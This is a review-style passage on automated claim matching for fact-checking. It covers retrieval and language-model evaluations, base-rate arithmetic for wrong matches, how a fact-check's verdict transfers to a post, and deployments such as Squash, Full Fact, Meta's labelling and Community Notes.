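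In about 65% of the 420 wrong answers the researchers read, a model had accepted a pair because both texts were about the same topic, such as vaccination, or quoted the same person. Sheng and colleagues built MTM to prevent this kind of mistake, which was still the most common one in models far more complex than BM25.

Translating the texts into English raised the small models' average same-language score from 66.7% to 71.3% and the large models' from 74.1% to 76.9%. But the best model's score fell from 83.2% to 81.9%, perhaps because its developers had trained it on 23 languages. Scores were low for some languages, including Hungarian and Burmese, but differences between languages persisted after translation, so they must come partly from the posts themselves.

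The language of the instructions can also affect a model's score. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2025) translated the instructions and tested newer models on the same 16,000 pairs. When the instructions were only a short question, translating it into the post's language lowered Qwen3 14B's score from 73.4% to 64.2%. Adding a description of the task removed this drop. Gemma 3 27B scored higher with translated instructions throughout, so English instructions are not best for every model. The highest same-language score, 85.2%, was only two points above the earlier study's best, but it came from a much smaller model. Neither study included the far stronger models released in 2026.

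### Fact-checks that turn up too often

The same researchers looked for retrieval bias, the tendency of a search to return certain fact-checks repeatedly, whether or not they are relevant. In a test with 1,239 matches from MultiClaim, the most frequent first result was a fragment of JavaScript that had ended up in the archive by mistake, which came first for 12 posts. A bare link to a Google Drive file came first for five.

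These errors are easy to remove and affected about 1% of the searches. A bias towards popular subjects would matter more, but the evidence for it is weak. Fact-checks about COVID-19 and Ukraine appeared often in the results, though an unbiased search would also return them often if many posts were about those subjects.

A score like success@10 doesn't show how often the first result is correct, and in this test the difference was large. The better of two embedding models had a correct fact-check in its top 20 for 88.5% of posts but in first place for only 38.8%. Having Qwen3 8B judge the candidates raised the share with a correct first choice to 63.1%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, left it almost unchanged at 38.9%. Some of the remaining errors may be correct matches missing from MultiClaim, but a user who opened only the first result would still often read about a different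 claim.

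## Deciding whether a match settles the claim

A matching system returns a ranked list of fact-checking articles for every input claim, even if no fact-checker has ever examined that claim. Using the first result requires deciding whether the article examines the claim and what its verdict implies about the post. To decide whether the article matches, a program can accept every result above a certain similarity score or use a classifier trained on matching and non-matching pairs. A language model can also compare the two texts and answer yes or no. Otherwise, a person has to read the article.

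### Similarity thresholds

The simplest option is to accept the top result if its score is at least some threshold $t$, and otherwise report no match. Ranking only requires scores to be comparable among candidates for the same post, but a single threshold also requires a score of, say, 0.7 to mean the same thing for every post.

BM25 scores don't meet this condition, because they tend to be higher for long posts. Embedding similarities have a fixed range but can also mislead. *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (Shaar, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) found that Sentence-BERT tends to give high scores even when the archive contains no relevant claim.

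Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga tested similarity thresholds with two embedding models on 1,000 pairs and got an F1 of about 77%, compared with 96% to 97% for their trained classifier and the best language model. But they set each threshold at the median similarity of matching pairs in a separate sample, so it was bound to reject about half of the true matches. Their F1 and accuracy figures together imply that the thresholds accepted almost no non-matching pairs and missed about 44% of the matching ones.

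A lower threshold would probably have scored better on this test. It might do worse on real search results, because a search returns wrong candidates that resemble the post, while most of the wrong pairs in the test combined unrelated texts.

### When most posts have no match

Even an accurate matcher makes many wrong matches if few posts repeat old claims. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 false posts, 120 repeat claims that fact-checkers have already examined. A matcher that finds 90% of these makes 108 correct matches. If it also wrongly matches 5% of the other 880 posts, it makes 44 wrong matches, so 71% of its 152 matches are correct.

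In general, if $\pi$ is the share of posts with a match in the archive, $r$ is the share of those that the matcher finds, and $f$ is the share of the other posts that it wrongly matches, then

$$\text{share of matches that are right}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

With a stricter threshold, the matcher might find 70% of the repeated claims and wrongly match 1% of the other posts. That gives 84 right matches and about nine wrong ones, so 90% of the matches are right, but the matcher misses 36 repeated claims instead of 12. Which setting is better depends on whether a person will check the matches before anyone acts on them.

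Matches can be much rarer than in this example. Shaar and colleagues went through 5,054 sentences from speeches and interviews and found only 125 that PolitiFact's archive could settle. On those transcripts, only about 31% of the matches that the example's matcher reported would be correct.

The example also understates the harm, because all its posts are false. Most fact-checks concern false claims, so a post matched to the wrong one will usually still be labeled "false", though for the wrong reason. Suppose the matcher also receives 1,000 true posts that no fact-check covers. At the same 5% error rate, it would make 50 more wrong matches, lowering the share of correct matches to 53%. Most of those 50 true posts would appear next to an article with the verdict "false".

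True posts seldom have a correct match. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) cite figures that put "true" and "mostly true" verdicts at only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's. Yet people often doubt things that are true. Wack and Warren collected posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of them and rated 51.4% of those true. Grok's verdicts aren't always right, but in a sample, another AI system, Perplexity, agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones.

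An empty search result is therefore weak evidence about whether a post is true, because the post may be a new falsehood or an accurate statement that no fact-checker thought worth an article.

### Yes-or-no judgements

A classifier or language model that compares the two texts directly can detect differences that a similarity score obscures. Its output depends on the definition of "match" it applies. In *Agent-based Automated Claim Matching with Instruction-following LLMs*, Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga (2025) had one language model write instructions for the task from ten pairs labelled as matching or not, rather than defining "match" themselves. A second model then followed those instructions on the same 1,000 test pairs used in the earlier study.

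The small model Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 96.9% with instructions written by Llama 3 8B, compared with 95.0% for the best hand-written prompt. Longer and more detailed instructions didn't help. One of Llama's prompts, which the researchers thought captured the task especially well, asked whether the two statements described "the same event, topic, or idea".

That definition suits this test better than it would suit real search results, because a model can reject most of the test's wrong pairs by topic alone. With real search results, it would make a model more likely to accept pairs that only share a topic, which was the most common mistake when Vykopal and colleagues tested candidates from an actual search.

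Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers can help or hurt, so a developer would have to test it on each model. In Vykopal and colleagues' tests on those harder pairs, it raised Qwen3 14B's same-language macro-F1 from 73.4% to 85.2% but lowered Gemma 3 27B's from 59.4% to 52.4%.

*FactReview* (2026) uses a stricter definition in a system that reviews scientific papers. The system must match its own list of a paper's claims to a reference list. It counts two claims as a match only if they express the same proposition under the same conditions, and it splits compound statements before comparing them. In an audit of 600 candidate pairs, 96.4% of the accepted matches were right, and the system found 94.1% of the true ones. Both claims in each pair came from the same paper, however, which makes matching easier than it is between a casual post and a large archive.

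People also find these decisions difficult. The three annotators who worked on Shaar and colleagues' transcripts agreed only moderately on whether a verified claim settled a sentence. A person can open the fact-checking article to look for the missing detail, while a classifier is usually given only the short verified claim or a summary.

### Carrying the verdict over

A system can have the right document and still reach the wrong conclusion. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), an automated fact-checker made 62 errors on claims with evidence, and it had all the reference evidence for 56 of them. Claim matching carries a similar risk, because a post can differ from the verified claim in a way that changes the verdict.

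The table shows five invented posts that a search could easily match to Nguyen's 2022 PolitiFact article on the shark claim.

| Invented post | Difference | What the article shows |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody is going to kill half a million sharks for the COVID-19 vaccine." | Negation | The post is right |
| "Half a million sharks could die for the COVID-19 vaccine, and taxpayers are funding it." | Additional claim | The part about sharks is false, but the article doesn't cover the funding |
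| "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the flu vaccine." | Another vaccine | Too little to decide, because Nguyen's finding was about COVID-19 vaccines |
| "Half a million sharks could be killed to make this year's COVID-19 vaccine." | Later date | Too little to decide, because a newer vaccine might contain squalene |
| "People still believe half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine. Nonsense!" | Quotation | The post is right to reject the claim |

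If a post directly denies a fact-checked claim, a reader can reverse the claim's true or false verdict and apply it to the post. This doesn't work when the two claims merely conflict. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga treat "the sky is blue" and "the sky is red" as a match because the same evidence settles both. But a "false" verdict on "the sky is red" wouldn't prove that the sky is blue, since it could be grey. The reader needs the fact-checking article's evidence as well as its verdict.

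Language models often reject pairs of contradictory claims. In one of Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's examples, one text said that the series *Friends* would stay on Netflix throughout 2019, and the other said it would leave after 2018. Two models rejected the match because the texts contradicted each other, although one fact-check could settle both.

Differences in numbers only sometimes matter. Snopes examined a figure of 550,000 sharks, and the later post said half a million, but both came from the same estimate. In Trump's claim about 700,000 manufacturing jobs, the verdict depends on the number. If someone posts PolitiFact's own figure, a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, the same article supports the post, even though it is labeled "False".

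*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs a language model to check that the claim and the evidence concern the same entity, event, period and population before comparing their numbers. The rule was written for automated fact-checking, but it would suit claim matching equally well.

A verdict can also go out of date. Glockner and colleagues read the web evidence for 100 misinformation claims in which their automatic search had found no leaks. They found supporting evidence for 40. In 35 cases the evidence was itself misinformation, but the other five claims had become true after someone made them. The 100 claims weren't a random sample of fact-checks, so 5% only roughly indicates how often this happens. Pisarevskaya and Zubiaga's first paper, from January 2025, describes "The president of the USA is Joe Biden" as correct at the time of writing, but the claim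 became false on 20 January.

Quotation is an especially awkward case for similarity scores, because a post that repeats a claim to refute it may contain every word of the verified claim. *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (Shaar, Alam and colleagues, 2021) includes a similar case from a 2016 presidential debate. The moderator, Chris Wallace, said that nine women had accused Trump of groping or kissing them without consent. Trump replied that the stories had been "largely debunked". PolitiFact had checked Trump's statement, and the dataset matches both sentences to that fact-check. A program that copied the verdict to both would judge Wallace's question by whether Trump's answer was true.

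### Finding the checkable sentences in a speech

Shaar, Georgiev and colleagues made deciding whether a match settles a claim part of the task. Their system takes a whole transcript and ranks its sentences, putting those the archive can settle first. A journalist could then start at the top of the list instead of searching the archive for each sentence.

To create the test data, they took seven transcripts of speeches and interviews from 2017 and 2018 and narrowed them down in four steps:

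1. Three annotators removed sentences that all of them considered not worth checking, which left 700 of the 5,054.
2. BM25 retrieved 15 PolitiFact claims for each remaining sentence, giving 10,500 pairs.
3. The annotators removed pairs that all three rejected, which left 1,694.
4. They labelled each remaining pair for stance, meaning whether the verified claim agrees or disagrees with the sentence, and for the verdict it implies about the sentence.

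A verified claim can agree or disagree with a sentence without showing whether the sentence is true. In 412 pairs, the verified claim clearly agreed or disagreed with the sentence, but only 198 pairs gave a clear verdict. For example, Trump said in an interview that immigration officers were getting the gang MS-13 "out by the thousands". PolitiFact had rated a nearly identical statement Mostly False, so the annotators labelled the sentence false. PolitiFact had also rated False Trump's claim that he had watched the officers "liberate towns" from the gang. That claim agrees with the interview sentence, but its verdict doesn't show how many gang members had left.

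Only two of the 262 pairs with a claim that PolitiFact had rated Half True gave a clear verdict, compared with 11% to 17% of the pairs for each other rating. But more than two fifths of the clear verdicts came from claims rated Mostly True or Mostly False. The annotators reduced these ratings to "true" or "false", which removed a qualification that the original fact-checker had thought important.

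The system calculates 19 scores for each pair, including BM25, several embedding similarities, and a language model's estimates of whether the verified claim follows from the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. For each kind of score, the best version keeps the five highest values among the verified claims, ignoring those rated Half True, and uses the largest. RankSVM then learns from these numbers how to rank the sentences.

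The table gives MAP for ranking sentences. In the last column, a sentence gets credit only if the system also ranks a correct verified claim in its top three.

| Method | MAP | MAP with a correct claim |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 on article bodies | 0.155 | 0.132 |
| Sentence-BERT on verified claims | 0.303 | 0.251 |
| RankSVM on BM25's top ten claims | 0.404 | 0.368 |
| RankSVM on the highest value of each score | 0.491 | 0.445 |
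| The same, ignoring Half True claims | 0.522 | 0.468 |

A MAP of 0.522 means that when a reader going down the list reaches a sentence the archive can settle, on average about half of the sentences read so far can be settled, compared with about one in 40 in the original transcripts. But the system doesn't predict the verdict, so the reader still has to work out whether each sentence is true.

BM25's results show how different this task is from ordinary ranking. For sentences known to have a relevant claim, BM25 on article bodies ranked the claims with a MAP of 0.892, the best of any single method, but it was poor at identifying which sentences had a relevant claim. The 0.892 also overstates how well it ranks, because BM25 had chosen most of the pairs that the annotators saw.

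Removing the estimates of agreement and contradiction lowered the best system's MAP from 0.522 to 0.475, so they add useful information beyond similarity. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because there were only seven transcripts.

### Claims that depend on context

Some sentences can't be judged without the ones around them. Shaar, Alam and colleagues sorted 695 pairs of input and verified claims from the PolitiFact debate data into four types. In 42% of pairs, the input claim made sense on its own and the verified claim settled it directly. In another 30%, the input claim also did, but the verified claim settled it only indirectly. In 18%, a reader had to work out what a word such as "she" or "it" referred to, and in 10% the input claim was spread over several sentences.

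They also made the test more realistic by training on debates up to 2018 and testing on those from 2019. The earlier ranker's MAP fell from 0.602 to 0.429, because politicians repeat themselves and a random split puts similar statements in both the training and test data.

One program supplied the missing context by replacing pronouns with the names they stood for. The ranker also received the scores of the three sentences before the input claim and the one after it. A neural network called Transformer-XH combined information from several sentences of the fact-checking article.

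| Type of pair | Earlier ranker | With debate context | With article context |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.429 | 0.532 | 0.468 |
| Settled directly | 0.661 | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Settled indirectly | 0.365 | 0.452 | 0.441 |
| Needs a reference resolved | 0.375 | 0.485 | 0.384 |
| Spread over several sentences | 0.161 | 0.385 | 0.226 |

Context from the debate helped most with claims spread over several sentences, but probably only about 14 of the 141 test pairs were of that type, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. Using both kinds of context gave 0.517, slightly less than the debate context alone. Shaar and colleagues point out that a fact-checking article is written to make sense by itself, whereas a debate is a conversation.

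Even with the right article, deciding whether a claim is true can take some reasoning. In the same 2016 debate, Trump said of Hillary Clinton, "She lied when she said she didn't call it the gold standard". "It" was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade deal, and PolitiFact had already checked whether Clinton had called it the gold standard. If she had, her denial was false. Whether she lied also depends on what she remembered and intended, which the earlier fact-check didn't cover.

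### Using the evidence without the verdict

An article whose verdict doesn't apply to a post may still contain facts that help check it. *From Articles to Premises* proposes storing those facts separately. A language model takes each sentence that links to a source and rewrites it to make sense outside the article. For example, "He took office in 2019" becomes a sentence that names Volodymyr Zelenskyy and the office. In a search across all the articles, rewriting improved MRR by up to 30% over the original sentences.

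Giving language models the extracted evidence also raised their macro-F1 for predicting verdicts by 10 to 20 points over the baseline. But each claim came with evidence from its own fact-check, so the test doesn't show how well the evidence would transfer to a different claim. A stored sentence about the ingredients of the 2022 vaccines would be a useful starting point for checking a post about this year's vaccine, but someone would still have to look up the new ingredients.

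## Putting the methods to work

Shaar and colleagues expected journalists to act on a colleague's published article but not on a machine's verdict. Interviews with fact-checkers mostly support this. But people who displayed automated matches on screen found they couldn't trust those either unless a person had reviewed them.

### What fact-checkers ask for

Full Fact interviewed fact-checkers from 24 organisations about the technology they wanted. According to Nakov and colleagues, most didn't expect anyone to use automated verdicts in the foreseeable future, and some thought software would never have the necessary intuition and creativity. A wrong verdict can also seriously damage the reputation of the organisation that publishes it. The fact-checkers did want help finding claims, including claims that someone had already checked.

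For *Autonomation, not Automation* (2022), Hrckova, Moro and colleagues interviewed nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations. One called finding out whether anyone had already checked a claim the "most cumbersome" part of the work, since it meant looking through fact-checks in English, French, Italian and German. The fact-checkers had no problem judging claims, and they want to keep doing it themselves partly because they enjoy it and partly because they distrust machines.

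The researchers then surveyed 24 fact-checkers in 20 European countries about 13 problems. They scored each problem by multiplying the median answers to two questions:

$$C=\text{how often it comes up (1 to 6)}\times\text{how difficult it is (1 to 5)}$$

Each problem's score is its severity multiplied by its frequency, so a moderate nuisance (3) that comes up several times a day (6) scores 18, while a serious problem (5) that seldom comes up (2) scores 10. The most pressing problems were monitoring the internet for false claims and finding evidence in official documents, videos and statistics. Searching existing fact-checks was more urgent in Eastern Europe than in the West, and more urgent for speakers of smaller languages. One interviewee said that false stories often reach Poland through Germany, so Polish fact-checkers have more to gain from German fact-checks than German fact-checkers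 have from Polish ones.

The survey is small and predates current language models. The researchers also chose the 13 problems partly because AI could plausibly help with them, so the ranking leaves out problems they thought AI couldn't fix.

Fact-checkers also want to search in the opposite direction, from a claim they have just checked to every post that repeats it. One respondent said this took up about half of the team's time. Some newsrooms have built their own tools. ClaimCheck's *A starter pack of claim matching for fact-checking in five steps* describes a multilingual tool for spotting false claims that politicians repeat on social media.

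### Squash

The Duke Reporters' Lab ran an ambitious public test of matching with Squash, a system it built to show fact-checks on screen during live speeches. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and led the project, gives a frank account of it in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform* (2021). Google's software turned the speech into text, ClaimBuster picked out the factual claims, and a search compared them with published fact-checks. If the search found a match, a summary appeared within seconds.

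Every step in Squash's process could fail. When a former governor of Iowa spoke of a powerful storm that "swept through Iowa", the transcript read "Armpit sweat". The search matched a remark by Donald Trump about men walking on the moon to a fact-check about road permits, because both contained the word "years". Squash often correctly matched Trump's statements on China, the economy and the border wall, but Adair gives no overall accuracy figure. The team eventually built a second tool, Gardener, that let an editor choose the best match or reject them all.

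A correct match could still confuse viewers. Each summary stayed up for 15 seconds so people could read it, and by then the candidates might have made two more claims. In a debate, a "False" rating could seem to apply to either speaker. The team also couldn't guarantee that the old claim was the same as the new one, so it labelled each summary "Related fact-check".

More often, Squash showed nothing. During a news conference by President Biden, it found two matches in more than an hour. It did best at debates and party conventions, where fact-checkers had covered the speakers heavily, and the team couldn't use it for state and local politics. Adair's colleagues estimated that Squash needed dozens of fact-checks on a single candidate, across many topics.

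Civic Tech Field Guide's *Squash* (2022) lists the project as "put to rest". Most of the tests used off-the-shelf search engines, and a current embedding model would probably not match a claim about the moon to a fact-check about a road permit. The screen would still be empty whenever nobody had fact-checked the claim.

### Full Fact, tiplines and Google's search tool

Full Fact uses its tools internally, so a mistake wastes some of a fact-checker's time but doesn't reach the public. One tool compares all the media that Full Fact monitors with the claims it has recently checked, according to the newsletter News Machines. Another, which picks out new claims worth checking, caught a misreported study of prostate cancer. Full Fact contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and alerted the newspaper, which published a correction. Because this was a new claim, the example isn't evidence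 that the matching tool works.

Messaging apps are harder to monitor because outsiders can't see private conversations, so fact-checkers depend on readers to forward suspicious messages to a tipline, a number that anyone can write to. In Hrckova and colleagues' survey, a tool that collects and sorts WhatsApp tips was one of the two ideas respondents raised most often. Matching suits tiplines because many people may ask about the same rumour, and one article can answer them all.

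In Magomere and colleagues' tests on Meedan's tipline data, even the best method often ranked a wrong article first. A tipline that automatically sent the first result would therefore often mislead people. It would be safer to offer several results or have a person choose.

Google's Fact Check Explorer relies on ClaimReview, a set of tags that Adair's team developed with Google and others to record who made a claim and what it was. Someone has to fill in the tags, and one organisation that Hrckova and colleagues interviewed found this very time-consuming when it tried it on fifteen claims. A fact-check published without tags can be hard to find in the Explorer, so an empty result may only mean that nobody had time to tag the article.

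### How platforms label repeated posts

Facebook has used matching on a far larger scale than any newsroom. In the European Union, when a fact-checker rates a post, Meta's software looks for identical or nearly identical posts and labels them too. According to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), fact-checkers' ratings led to labels on more than 17 million Facebook items in the EU and three neighbouring countries from July to December 2025. The ratings were based on more than 120,000 articles, so each article led to roughly 140 labelled items on average.

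The same document reports how often people who started to share a labelled post gave up. Outside tiny Liechtenstein, the rate ranged from 28.7% in Romania to 62.4% in Portugal. The document doesn't give the rate for unlabelled posts, so we can't tell how many people would have given up anyway. The figures also don't show how many labels were wrong.

This matching is much narrower than the kind researchers study. A near-copy of a post usually makes the same claim, so the same verdict nearly always applies. But the method misses rewordings. It probably would not have matched the 2021 shark post to an earlier post about 550,000 sharks, although one Snopes article covers both.

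Meta has replaced its professional fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, which volunteers write and rate. It announced the change on 7 January 2025. Meta (2025) told its Oversight Board that a note appears only if enough contributors find it helpful, including people who have usually disagreed about earlier notes. Notes can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. According to Meta's *Community Notes* (updated September 2026), contributors also vote on whether to add a note to near-copies of the post.

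| | Fact-checking programme, EU | Community Notes, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the post | Professional fact-checkers | Volunteers who usually disagree |
| Near-copies | Software labels them automatically | Software finds them, and contributors decide |
| Effect on reach | Facebook shows false posts to fewer people | None |

X can attach a note to a picture instead of a post. When it introduced this feature in 2023, the note was meant to appear on every post with the same image. The company preferred to miss some copies rather than label the wrong pictures, according to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*. Even when the image matches exactly, the note may not belong on the post, because someone may have posted the false picture to debunk it.

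Notes have so far covered few of the posts that professionals have debunked. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% on X. Meta replied that its system is still new and already labels twice as many posts a day as the old American programme did. Meta can be labelling more posts overall and still miss most of those AFP checked, since volunteers may choose different ones. But the posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud, even though an article was available to link to.

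One reason is that most notes never appear. In 2025, Meta said it had published only 6% of the notes written, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. Notes can also come late, though estimates of the delay on X vary widely. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers with an obvious interest in the matter, puts the average at 14 days. ProPublica found a median of just over five hours for the posts it studied in early November 2023. The samples differ, and a few very late notes can raise an average without affecting the median. Both delays are long, given that some viral claims do half their spreading in the first ten minutes.

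Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries on 9 September 2026, as a step towards ending professional fact-checking there. The public can't see the notes during the test, and fact-checking continues (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). The Oversight Board objected the next day that notes can't replace fact-checking because they often rely on it (*Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, The Straits Times, 2026). In the EU, the fact-checking programme was still running when Meta reported in March, but the company was keeping it under review.

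### What the archive lacks

Both labels and notes depend on new fact-checks. Squash shows what happens when there are too few, and the problem gets worse over time if organisations stop publishing. People could still use an archive that closed today to check old rumours for years, but it would not cover new claims about next month's election.

The archive's coverage is also uneven because fact-checkers choose claims that seem important to their own audience. Hrckova and colleagues found that none of the organisations they interviewed had general written guidelines for choosing claims, and some avoided checking influencers for fear of a backlash from their followers. If no one has checked a local Polish rumour, there is no article to retrieve, even if better translation makes German articles useful in Poland.

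Matching also spreads the archive's mistakes. At 140 items per article, one wrong verdict could mislabel well over a hundred posts before anyone noticed. Even a correct verdict can go out of date quickly, as with Nakov and colleagues' example of a claim about infection rates that is wrong one week and right the next. A matching system therefore needs a way to withdraw a label from every matched post when the fact-checker corrects or updates the article.

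### A working order

For someone with a suspicious post, the evidence favours this order:

1. Search the archive, and read any article that seems to match before using its verdict.
2. If nothing matches, look for evidence about the claim, with software to help find it and a person to judge it.
3. Use style, emotion and spread only to decide which posts to deal with first.

The main argument for starting with the archive is cost. Suppose that searching and reading the results takes time $s$, checking a claim from scratch takes time $e$, and the search settles the claim with probability $p$. Searching first takes $s+(1-p)e$ on average, which is less than $e$ whenever

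$$p>\frac{s}{e}$$

If a search takes five minutes and a full check takes four hours, searching first saves time on average as long as more than about 2% of searches succeed. In Shaar and colleagues' transcripts, PolitiFact's archive could settle about 2.5% of all sentences, which is barely enough, but 18% of those left after the annotators had removed the ones not worth checking. At 18%, searching first would cut the average time per claim from 240 minutes to about 202, a useful but modest saving that assumes the search finds every match. The saving could be much larger for viral rumours, which repeat more.

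The calculation leaves out wrong matches, which are the strongest reason to be careful with this order. Missing a match means repeating a few hours of work, but a wrong match can put a "false" label on a true post. An old article may also discourage a busy reader from looking for newer evidence. Both risks are smaller if a person reads the article first. Automatic labelling is easier to defend for near-copies because they leave little to judge.

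A language model with web search may combine the first two steps by finding the old fact-check and fresh evidence together. The user still needs to know which of the two the answer is based on, because a journalist's fact-check of the same claim deserves more trust than a model's reading of a few web pages.

The third step often has to come first, because a platform can't ask people to review every post and needs some way to choose. It could still search the archive for every post, because the search is fast enough. In 2019, Adler and Boscaini-Gilroy could compare a new claim with all their stored claims in about 0.3 seconds. The platform could then use the weaker signals to sort the posts that need human review. How widely a post has spread is the most useful of these signals for setting priorities, and a low score for style or emotion should never clear a post.

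None of these studies or deployments compared the full sequence of steps with an alternative, so the case for it relies on evidence about the separate steps. It also depends on fact-checkers publishing new findings with proper tags after step 2, so that the next person to see the claim can stop at step 1.
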